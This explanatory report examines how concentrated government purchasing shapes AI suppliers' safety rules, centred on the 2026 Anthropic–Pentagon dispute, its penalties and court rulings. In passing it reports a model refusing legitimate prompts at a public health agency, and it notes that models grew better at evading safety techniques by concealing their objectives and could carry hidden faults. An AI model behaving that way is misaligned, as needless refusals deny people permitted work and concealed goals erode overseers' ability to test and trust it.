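# How concentrated government purchasing power shapes the safety norms of AI suppliers

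## How a government buyer gains power over its suppliers

Governments buy a great deal from private firms, and the conditions they attach to these purchases can change how those firms behave. The US Department of Defense committed $420 billion to contracts in fiscal year 2020, according to its report *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022). (The administration has called it the Department of War since September 2025; "the Pentagon" refers to the department under either name.) A supplier that depends on such a customer will often change its designs, accounting or safety rules to keep the work.

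Companies that develop AI now face the same pressure. They limit the use of their models through safeguards, which include contract terms, monitoring of customers' use, and training models to refuse certain requests. A safety norm is any safety rule that a supplier follows in practice, whether or not a law requires it. A government that dislikes a safeguard can offer money for its removal or punish the firm that keeps it, as the Pentagon did in early 2026 with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A government that wants more safeguards can pay firms to add them or punish firms that don't. How well either attempt works depends on how much the supplier and the government need each other.

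### One buyer and few sellers

A monopsony, the buying-side counterpart of a monopoly, is a market with one buyer, or one so large that sellers must largely accept its terms. Sellers have few or no other buyers to turn to, so a monopsonist can offer less than it could if it had to compete for them. In the textbook case, each extra unit it orders raises the price of all the others, so it orders fewer units than competing buyers would and pays less for each. A buyer strong enough to set the price can also set the design, the testing, the bookkeeping and the rules for using the product after delivery.

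The weapons market comes close to having a single buyer. An American firm cannot legally sell a guided missile to a private customer, and it needs the US government's permission to sell one to a foreign government. There is also little private demand for weapons such as torpedoes. In a 2022 report, the Pentagon acknowledged that it is often "the only customer for a particular product or service".

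A government buyer gains power over a supplier when the supplier invests in facilities that have little value to other customers. The Heritage Foundation's *Promoting Defense Industry Competition for National Security’s—Not Competition’s—Sake* gives the example of a shipyard fitted out for submarines, which costs billions of dollars, to show the barriers facing new competitors. Once the owner has spent that money, the yard is worth little to anyone but the Navy, so the owner has strong reason to accept what the Navy asks. But the high cost also keeps rivals away, which leaves the Navy with few other suppliers.

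Sellers have in fact become scarce. During the 1990s the number of aerospace and defense prime contractors, the firms that contract directly with the government, shrank from 51 to five: Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing. The Department of Defense also counted US suppliers by type of weapon:

| Type of weapon | 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
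| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Torpedoes | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Much of the fall in the number of defense suppliers had happened by 1998. Shrinking defense budgets encouraged mergers. Long gaps between new programs also contributed, because a firm that loses one competition may be unable to keep its designers employed and its factory running until the next.

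A government loses much of its advantage as a monopsonist when it depends on a sole source, the only supplier able or allowed to provide a product. Only one maker of tracked combat vehicles is left, so the Pentagon can hardly threaten to buy them elsewhere. Economists call a market with one buyer and one seller a bilateral monopoly. Theory alone can't predict which side will get the better terms, because that depends on which can hold out longer and which would lose more if negotiations broke down.

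Across major weapons and equipment, only 15 to 40 percent of the Pentagon's contract money has historically gone through competitions with at least two bidders, compared with 50 to 60 percent for its purchases as a whole. Suppliers that own the technical data for a system can also lock the buyer in for decades of repairs and upgrades. Still, the Pentagon reported that studies had found no strong correlation between supplier consolidation and higher program prices. This is some evidence that a buyer with a say over every future program keeps considerable power even over a lone seller. The Pentagon said it was more worried about scarce supplies, weaker incentives to innovate and fragile supply chains.

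Dependence on either side affects safety. A government will hesitate to ban its only submarine builder for unsafe conduct, and a builder with only one customer will hesitate to refuse that customer's unsafe request.

### The levers, from mildest to harshest

A government buyer has several ways to press a supplier. In rough order of force they are:

1. Specifications: the government describes what it will buy, and a firm that wants the sale builds to that description. A firm that dislikes the description can decline to bid and loses nothing else.
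2. Choice of winner: officials can score bids on safety, or on willingness to accept a contract term, and give the work to a rival.
3. Termination for convenience: most ordinary federal contracts let the government end them without any fault by the supplier. The government then pays for finished work and the costs of winding up, but not for the profit the supplier expected on the rest.
4. Bans on new contracts: suspension (temporary) and debarment (longer-term) shut a firm out of new federal contracts, and they apply across agencies, not only at the one that imposed them.
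5. Supply chain exclusion: through a formal finding, a supply chain risk designation, the government can keep a supplier's products out of certain systems on security grounds, even where another contractor would have built them in. The law that the Pentagon first invoked against Anthropic, section 3252 of the military code, covers only products and services bound for the Pentagon, according to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (2026), a law firm's note to contractors.
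6. Compulsion: the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require firms to accept government orders and fill them ahead of others. Anthropic alleged in its complaint, which *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation* (2026) reproduces, that the Pentagon threatened to use the act to obtain unlimited use of Claude.

A contract ban mostly costs a firm its sales to the government. Supply chain exclusion can also cost it sales to other companies, because those companies want to protect their own sales to the government. Under compulsion, a firm can no longer walk away, which is the option that limits the government's power in every other case.

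### Ordinary contracts and "other transactions"

How much of this force the government needs depends partly on the kind of agreement it signs. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, explained the differences in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). Ordinary federal contracts follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a rulebook for government purchasing. Under its rules for commercial products, an agency buys on roughly the same terms as other customers. The starting point is then the seller's usage policy, the contract terms that prohibit certain uses of its AI models. The agency can ask for broader rights, but the company has to agree, and it often wants something in return.

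Agencies also buy AI as an add-on to software they already license, or from a catalog with terms negotiated in advance by the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency. In either case, an individual agency has little room to change the terms. Another part of the regulation allows full negotiation, but agencies in a hurry tend to avoid it because it is slow.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation does not apply to "other transaction" agreements, which agencies use for research, prototypes and some production. The parties negotiate the terms themselves. In 2025 the Pentagon used these agreements for awards worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. An agreement can include the supplier's safeguards, but it can also include an "any lawful use" term, which lets the government use a model for any legal purpose, whatever the supplier's usage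 policy says. Even a right to terminate for convenience exists only if the parties include it.

An AI company selling through an ordinary commercial contract starts with a regulation in its favor. An "other transaction" has no default terms, so the company has only its bargaining position to rely on, and the government can also lose out if it bargains badly. Tillipman argues that the commercial route, with its emphasis on speed, has left agencies without adequate audit rights, data protection or safeguards against lock-in, and considers this failure more consequential than any limit the companies have imposed.

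### When a supplier gives way

Bargaining position can be put in rough arithmetic. A supplier under pressure to drop a safeguard gives it up when

*G* + *B* > *S* + *W* + *L* + *R*

On the left, *G* is the government business at risk and *B* is the other business that the government can block. The terms on the right are the costs of dropping the safeguard. *S* is lost sales to customers other than the government and its contractors, *W* is the cost of losing and replacing staff who object, *L* is the added legal liability, and *R* is the damage to reputation. Each is an expected amount, so a loss of $100 million with a 50% chance of happening counts as $50 million.

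Suppose a company has revenue of $10 billion a year. Of this, $200 million comes from the defense ministry, $3 billion from firms that also sell to the ministry, and $6.8 billion from customers with no tie to it. The ministry wants the company to drop a safeguard. Managers estimate that doing so would cost $800 million a year: $400 million in lost outside sales, $200 million from staff departures, $100 million in expected liability and $100 million from damage to the company's reputation.

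If the ministry can withhold only its own purchases, *G* is $200 million and *B* is zero. Dropping the safeguard would cost the company $800 million and save it $200 million, so it keeps the safeguard. If the ministry can also tell its contractors to stop dealing with the company, *B* rises to as much as $3 billion and *G* + *B* to $3.2 billion, four times the cost of giving in. Once the company expects to lose more than $600 million of its contractor business, a fifth of the total, it loses less by dropping the safeguard, even though the ministry itself accounts for only 2 percent of its revenue.

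The arithmetic is incomplete. Some founders will refuse whatever the financial consequences, and a company that gives in once may face another demand. It may also have a third option, such as a lawsuit or a compromise. The left side also depends on whether the threat is believable, since a government that cuts off a useful supplier loses the product too.

Anthropic's court filings of March 2026 give figures for several of these terms, and The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* reports the main ones. The company expected to lose more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue from existing and expected Pentagon contracts. It had also expected more than $500 million from the public sector in 2026, which could shrink or disappear if defense contractors cut ties. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, estimated that the government's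 actions could cut 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", counting customers who might drop Claude out of caution. On these estimates, most of the potential loss was in *B*.

*B* depended on what customers feared as well as on what the law allowed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in a post that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic" (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Casts Cloud of Doubt Over Anthropic’s AI Business*). The formal designation was much narrower and applied only to work on defense contracts, according to Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). Even so, according to the filings, one financial technology firm halved a $10 million contract, and more than 100 corporate customers wrote in with questions. Figma, which makes design software, had built AI features on Claude for products that it sells to federal agencies,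 and it told investors that the designation might hurt those sales (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others*, 2026).

These estimates came from a company asking a court for relief, so it had a strong incentive to stress the harm. Its revenue then rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third. That growth more than made up for any business lost to the dispute, though nobody can say how much faster sales would have grown otherwise.

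### Is the US government a dominant buyer of AI?

A buyer is dominant over a firm if the firm cannot easily do without the buyer's business, or without other business the buyer could bar it from. The US government's purchases alone do not come close to making it dominant over the two leading independent AI companies.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, which Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, took from the company's stock market filing, works out at about $185 million a day. The company's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was a two-year prototype award, by Anthropic's own announcement, with a ceiling of $200 million. The entire ceiling therefore equals a little more than one day's sales. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the same quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*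 (2026), so the same ceiling is worth just under two days to it. (The two companies have historically counted revenue differently, so their totals are not strictly comparable.)

The government's share of Anthropic's revenue was larger when the quarrel began. At the company's sales rate in the first quarter of 2026, the $150 million it expected from the Pentagon was about 0.8 percent of its revenue, and the $500 million it expected from the whole public sector was 2.6 percent. By the third quarter, the company had grown so much that the same sums would have been 0.2 and 0.7 percent. An AI company's dependence on the government can change within months, much faster than that of a shipyard, which lasts for decades.

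Known contract values are an imperfect guide to how much a supplier sells to the government. A contract's ceiling is only the maximum the government may spend, and purchases made through cloud providers or software resellers may not be recorded as government business. At Anthropic, however, no single customer accounted for more than 10 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra that draws on the filing. US accounting rules treat the federal government as one customer for this purpose, so 10 percent is also the upper bound for all federal agencies combined.

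xAI is the exception, because of its owner. It belongs to SpaceX, the rocket and satellite company, which earned 20.9 percent of its 2025 revenue from the US government, down from 25.2 percent in 2023, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *One Number From SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Disclosures* (2026). That is about $3.9 billion. The unit that contains xAI and the social network X brought in $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, as Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) reported, or about $3.3 billion at an annual rate. The government thus spends more with SpaceX than the AI unit earns from all its customers. A quarrel over one of xAI's safeguards could put rocket and satellite contracts at risk, so the *G* in its inequality is far bigger than its own government sales.

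Anthropic and OpenAI are more vulnerable to a government buyer's power to block their other business. Either company could absorb an exclusion that covered only work on defense contracts. But if every firm that sells to the military had to stop dealing with an AI company, it would have few large corporate customers left, and Bloomberg Government quoted a warning that this would be "a death blow" to Anthropic. Even an exclusion of uncertain reach does some damage. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the dispute might lead customers to delay or forgo purchases or to demand extra contractual protection, whatever the courts decide.

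The government can also constrain AI companies without buying anything. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, and the company disabled them for all its customers to be sure of complying, as Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reported. The department later lifted the restrictions. A company deciding how to respond to a government buyer's demand has to consider that the same government also licenses, investigates and regulates it.

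The Pentagon is less dependent on any one AI company than on its submarine builders. It made awards to four AI companies in 2025, and when it broke with Anthropic, the other three were ready to take over the work. The Pentagon's threat to leave a supplier is therefore more believable than it would be against a sole source, at least while the rivals' models can do the same job and their makers accept the Pentagon's terms.

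Judging a dispute between a government and a supplier over safety requires knowing what the buyer wanted as well as the size of the contract. The buyer may have wanted more safety, less safety, or only that no private company could veto lawful uses. It also matters how the buyer applied pressure and whether that pressure affected the supplier's other customers. The supplier's position depends on whether it had other sales or was hard to replace. The last consideration is whether a court, a legislature or an independent office within the government could check the buyer.

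## Anthropic and the Pentagon: the demand, the refusal and the penalties

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024, under restrictions that Anthropic had written. Late in 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove them. Anthropic dropped all but two, and the government responded with penalties that extended far beyond the contract. The fullest public account is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The court ruled for Anthropic, but it took its chronology from facts the government did not dispute and quoted the Pentagon's reasons at length.

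### Use under restrictions, 2024 to 2025

From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic built for national security customers and supplied through partner companies. The commercial version of Claude combines training, monitoring and a usage policy, and its monitoring software can sometimes interrupt harmful activity. Claude Gov's monitoring software recorded a risk score for each prompt but could not interrupt the model, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

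The dispute was about Anthropic's usage policy. By January 2026 the version for Pentagon work was already looser than the commercial one, allowing offensive cyber operations, the study of foreign intelligence and some intelligence gathering. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without a human decision. Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the policy, so it would have had to learn of a breach from someone else.

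For a long time the Pentagon did not treat the two prohibitions as a security problem, though they were in force throughout its vetting of Anthropic and the approvals and deals that followed. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency cleared Anthropic to support Top Secret work. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA) gave Claude the highest cloud security approvals for unclassified data. The two-year agreement worth up to $200 million followed in July, and in August the GSA announced a deal to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government.

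### The demand for "any lawful use"

In fall 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic it would have to remove every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except the two prohibitions. It had therefore loosened its safety norms considerably through ordinary bargaining, before anyone threatened a penalty.

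Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language from December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026. Amodei gave different reasons for the two prohibitions. On weapons, he objected mainly that Claude was not yet reliable enough and that a mistake could be grave. Better models might one day remove that objection.

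Anthropic was worried about both surveillance law and the behavior of its model, Claude. A government may lawfully hold many scattered records about a person, but until recently it lacked the staff to read and combine them for millions of people. Anthropic argued that "AI fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans" and that existing law did not anticipate this. It also feared that Claude would collect more about Americans than its user intended. Better models might reduce this unintended collection, but they would worsen the legal problem by making it easier to combine large numbers of records.

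On January 9, 2026, while the talks continued, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the Pentagon's position general policy. His AI strategy memo required an "any lawful use" term in every department contract for AI services, under a heading that included "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". This was regulation by contract, which sets rules for an industry through purchase conditions instead of laws or regulations. The memo also made compromise harder, because Anthropic would now need an exception to a rule that its competitors had to follow.

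Both sides also argued in public. In January, Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on democratic governments' use of AI, and he discussed the subject with The New York Times on February 12. Hegseth said that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Officials later cited Anthropic's publicity as one of their reasons for penalizing it.

### The ultimatum

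Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, on February 24. By Heck's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses.

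If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Alternatively, the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare the company essential to national security, and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Together, these threats weakened Anthropic's bargaining position. Amodei had repeatedly offered to walk away and help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Exclusion would have made leaving far more expensive, and compulsion would have made it impossible. Large outside sales protect a supplier against a threat to its contract and, to some degree, against exclusion, but not against an order to deliver.

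The combination of threats is also evidence of what the Pentagon wanted. Both threats fit the aim of preventing any supplier from limiting lawful military uses, since the Pentagon would either force the company to drop its limits or exclude it. They are hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, because a government that expected a company to secretly corrupt its software would be unlikely to force that company to keep supplying it. Yet the risk described in section 3252, the law behind the first designation, is sabotage or similar subversion by an adversary.

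Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He wrote that military decisions belong to the department, not private companies, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

### Three penalties

President Trump announced the first penalty on social media at 3:47 p.m. on February 27, a little over an hour before the deadline. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the second and ordered the third.

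| Penalty | Date in 2026 | Who had to comply | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential order | February 27 | Every federal agency | All use of Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out at agencies such as the Pentagon |
| Contractor ban | February 27 | Every company doing business with the military | Any commercial activity with Anthropic, even if unrelated to military work |
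| Formal designations | March 3 | The Pentagon and its suppliers | Anthropic's products in national security procurement |

The presidential order directly reduced Anthropic's sales to the government. Within days, the State Department, the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and many other agencies were cutting off Claude. The agency that maintains the nuclear weapons stockpile issued stop-work orders. Many of the other agencies, including the housing finance regulator, had no part in national security, so the order plainly went beyond addressing military risk.

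The contractor ban was potentially the most damaging penalty. On its face, it would have forced an aircraft manufacturer that used Claude to answer customers' emails to stop doing so or give up its military business. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized the ban. But Hegseth had not withdrawn it by late August, and the Pentagon could have enforced it quietly by declining to renew contracts with firms that ignored it.

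The formal designations were narrower. One rested on section 3252. The other, which Anthropic contested in a separate case (*Brief of Petitioner*, 2026), rested on a 2018 law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Croxton (2026) noted in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the "supply-chain risk" label more often goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. The Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and told officials to write the prohibition into contractors' agreements.

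Anthropic had received a threat but no formal notice of the evidence against it. After Hegseth's post, the company said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that neither the Pentagon nor the White House had contacted it about the state of the talks. Michael's four-page memo setting out the security case is dated March 2, three days after the public announcement.

The two sides were still negotiating on March 4, the day after the formal designation, when Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here". The government's lawyers argued that the continued negotiation proved that the penalties were not punishment for Anthropic's public statements. But the negotiation is at least as consistent with the government using the penalties as leverage to obtain the contract term.

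### The Pentagon's reasons

The Pentagon's most basic argument was that the elected president and Congress, rather than an unelected supplier, should decide how the country fights and what its armed forces may not do. If surveillance law has fallen behind technology, Congress can change it, and voters can replace a Congress that fails to, but they cannot vote out a company over its usage policy. The problem also grows with the number of suppliers, since an officer planning an operation might have to check several companies' lists of forbidden uses before choosing a model. Hegseth put the argument most harshly, accusing Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

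Anthropic accepted much of this. It replied that it was declining to sell Claude for two purposes and that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. In its brief, Anthropic wrote that it had never challenged the department's right to choose its contractors and negotiate its terms.

This is a good answer when the buyer has substitutes. In February 2026 the Pentagon may have had few for some of its work. In June it announced that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider" (Fortune, 2026), which implies that it had relied on one. If a buyer cannot quickly replace a supplier, a restriction imposed by that supplier works somewhat like a veto.

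Michael also argued that getting an exception from Anthropic could take too long. In a court declaration, he recalled the company's leaders saying at a meeting on December 4, 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of Anthropic's prohibitions. If drones attacked a ship faster than its crew could approve each shot, an automated defense might fall under the ban on autonomous weapons. The captain would not have time to call Anthropic, so a rule that seemed reasonable in a planning meeting could lead to deaths.

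The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. The "approval role" Michael described was an offer to make exceptions to that policy. The offer was more flexible than an absolute ban, but an officer would indeed have needed a company employee's approval before acting. In practice, unless the model itself refused, the officer could have gone ahead without approval and left lawyers to dispute it afterward, because Anthropic had no means of stopping a use that breached the contract.

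The Pentagon also argued that Anthropic might tamper with its models. Michael's memo raised the possibility that the company would disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that a deployed model does not change by itself, and that the company cannot access it, switch it off or read the Pentagon's prompts. The government offered nothing to contradict this and dropped the claim.

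It kept a narrower version of the argument, that Anthropic trains every replacement model and could build its own moral judgments or hidden faults into one before delivery. This argument has force because tests show how a model behaves only in the situations testers thought of, and nobody can yet read the rest of its behavior from its internal workings. According to Nolan, Anthropic has told investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline.

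Anthropic answered that the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new model on prompts that resemble the real work before approving it, and that Anthropic does not run or supervise those tests. The Pentagon also decides when to adopt a new model and can keep the old one. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque. So the argument supports strict testing of every supplier much better than it supports excluding one.

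According to the government, only a loss of trust set Anthropic apart. But the government also told the court that the danger of tampering existed regardless of its contractual rights. If so, Anthropic would not have removed the danger by accepting the "any lawful use" term on February 27, even though Hegseth had offered acceptance as the way to avoid the designation.

### The incidents

The Pentagon cited Anthropic's conduct to explain its loss of trust. During an active military operation, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a conversation with a company that supplied the Pentagon with operational software. Michael saw this as a sign that Anthropic might interfere. Before the penalties, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the government identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop it. The court record does not show whether the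 executive was asking about reliability, law or ethics. Such a question might be ordinary product support, though an officer in the middle of an operation could reasonably hear it as a warning.

The government's lawyers also cited Claude's refusal of some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic said it worked promptly with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the record shows that the agency suspected bad faith or was unhappy with the result. Still, this is the most concrete harm the government identified, and it shows that safeguards trained into a model can unintentionally obstruct legitimate public work.

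In an internal message of February 27, Amodei dismissed the protections in OpenAI's new Pentagon agreement as "safety theater" and accused both parties of lying about them. The message was unlikely to rebuild trust, but the press published it on March 4, a day after the formal designation and too late to have influenced the decision.

### What refusing cost Anthropic

The available figures fill in part of the supplier's inequality, *G* + *B* > *S* + *W* + *L* + *R*. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the penalties, if they stood, would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. Its finance chief feared losing "multiple billions" in 2026. If that means at least $2 billion, the threatened loss was at least 20 times the contract's maximum annual value. At Anthropic's sales rate in the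 first quarter of 2026, $2 billion was almost 11 percent of annual revenue.

The expected loss was smaller than the threatened one because the legal basis for the widest penalty was weak. If Anthropic thought the penalties had a one-in-four chance of lasting, a threatened loss of $2 billion would be an expected loss of $500 million.

The harm to Anthropic from giving in is harder to estimate from outside. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic's appeal in a personal capacity, which suggests that AI staff care about such limits and that *W*, the harm from losing staff who object, could have been large.

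Anthropic may not have based its decision on a financial calculation. It told the court that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also told prospective investors that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must by law balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. A conventional company with impatient shareholders might have found the same threat much harder to resist.

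Refusing may also have won customers. *Having Your Own Government Try To Destroy You*, a commentary from the days after the announcement, looked at a market that tracks the value of Anthropic's stock and judged the attack good for business, at least temporarily. Traders' bets are only indirect evidence of consumer demand, and they don't measure how many people subscribed to Claude out of sympathy. Any customers who did subscribe for that reason would give Anthropic a reason not to give in later, since it would risk losing them.

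Evidence of the financial cost to Anthropic comes mainly from the prospectus for its planned public share offering. Business Standard reported that the company warned in the prospectus that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of the president's order and the Pentagon's designation. The warning describes a continuing risk and does not quantify any losses already suffered.

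An amended filing in early November showed that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributed the change to the cost of computing power. Revenue also grew more slowly than in the spring. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributed this to strong competition, unpopular model releases and possibly the season, and did not list the Pentagon as a cause. Anthropic continued to pursue a stock market listing despite the dispute, filing *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 17.

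The known losses are small compared with the prediction. One partner, which had a multimillion-dollar annual contract with Anthropic, switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Others reduced or reconsidered their business with Anthropic.

Anthropic's later growth does not prove that the company exaggerated, because a court suspended the presidential order, the contractor ban and one of the two designations on March 26, after only 27 days. For that reason, the district court gave little weight to the government's argument that the growth proved Anthropic had suffered no real stigma. The revenue figures reflect penalties that a court had largely blocked, and nobody knows what a lasting contractor ban would have cost.

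### Government use of Anthropic's models after the break

The suspension left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by lawful means. By mid-June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to its own announcement, and Hegseth declared that it had expelled the company "forever". In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was close to moving the last classified work. The 180 days originally allowed for removal would have ended on September 1, so replacing Claude took more than half a year even with other suppliers available.

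Meanwhile, other parts of the government were moving toward working with Anthropic. On April 7 the company announced Project Glasswing, which offered its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies and gave government partners access. On April 17 Amodei and senior White House officials discussed ways to collaborate. According to news reports that the court cited, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies' use of Mythos, and the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to deploy it.

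The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was reportedly using Anthropic's newest model within about two months of the designation, even though the Pentagon had called the company an unacceptable security threat. One practical explanation is that defending software involves neither autonomous weapons nor mass surveillance, so the two sides could work together on it without settling their dispute. The reported use also suggests that a supplier with an unusually capable product has some protection from a dominant buyer, even one that has publicly vowed to stop using the supplier's products.

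In September, a federal appeals court upheld the designation made under the 2018 law (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). By early December, there was no public sign that Anthropic had dropped either prohibition or that the Pentagon had made an exception to its "any lawful use" rule.

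## What the courts and Congress did about the Anthropic penalties

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9, 2026, because the Pentagon had used two laws against it and challenges under them go to different courts. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its public statements. In September, an appeals court in Washington considered much of the same evidence and ruled that the Pentagon had lawfully excluded the company after it refused a contract term. An AI company that refuses the Pentagon's terms now has protection against some penalties but not others.

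### Two laws with different definitions

Congress passed section 3252 in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2011 because it was worried that the global trade in computer parts had exposed the Pentagon's networks to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for using the law described the threat as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements".

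The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 has broader wording. The appeals court's decision in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026) sets out the text, which is section 4713 of the federal code on public contracts.

| | Section 3252 | The 2018 law |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, extracting data, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
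| What it protects | The Pentagon's national security systems | Information technology used by federal agencies |
| Who can invoke it | The defense secretary | The head of an agency |
| Advance warning to the supplier | None in the statute | Notice and a chance to respond, unless national security makes the matter urgent |
| Where the supplier can sue | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |

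Under either law, the official must state in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

The difference in wording mattered because Anthropic had restricted Claude openly. A company that tells a customer what its product may not do is hardly a saboteur and is difficult to describe as an adversary. But such a company is certainly a "person", and training a model to refuse requests is, in one ordinary sense, manipulating its design.

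### The California ruling

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on free speech, due process, the meaning of section 3252 and the contractor ban.

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the penalties would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial reason for the penalties. The government could still win by proving that it would have imposed the same penalties anyway. Its lawyers argued that a company's statements while negotiating a contract are not protected speech. Lin disagreed because Anthropic was arguing publicly about how the government should use powerful AI, a matter of public concern.

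Lin judged the government's motive mainly from what officials had written. Emil Michael wrote in a memo that Anthropic's risk level had risen as it behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". No document had recorded a supply chain concern until the quarrel became public. The government replied that the Pentagon would have judged the risk the same way if Anthropic had refused quietly, but Lin found that the government had not proved this.

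That is probably the most contestable part of her ruling. Hegseth's ultimatum tied the designation only to the contract term, which suggests that a quiet refusal might have been enough to trigger it. The memo's complaints about publicity suggest otherwise. Both would make sense if the refusal triggered the penalties and the publicity made them harsher. In that case, the Pentagon might have been able to defend a narrow exclusion, but would have had much more trouble defending a government-wide ban.

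Courts usually give officials more freedom to respond to speech by their own employees and contractors than to speech by other citizens. Lin decided that this extra freedom did not apply because the penalties affected private business unrelated to any government contract and were meant to deter other companies. She added that Anthropic would have won even under the test that is more lenient toward officials. At the hearing, a government lawyer would not say whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president.

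The due process claim arose because the government had publicly branded Anthropic a security threat and taken away its right to compete for federal work before letting it see or answer the evidence. Lin held that only real urgency could justify this, and she saw none, partly because the Pentagon decides when to install a new model. An earlier exchange could also have corrected the memo's main technical error, the belief that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. In support, she cited a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier that required the Pentagon to give notice before labeling Hesai Technology, a Chinese sensor manufacturer, a "Chinese military company".

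Lin read section 3252 as a law against covert acts, which did not cover an open disagreement about contract terms or a supplier's awkward questions. She reasoned that if the secretary could designate any company he found hard to trust, the limits Congress had written into the law would be meaningless.

The Pentagon had also broken its own procedures. Its regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. He finished it only after Hegseth had announced the designation. Nobody recorded which milder measures the department had considered.

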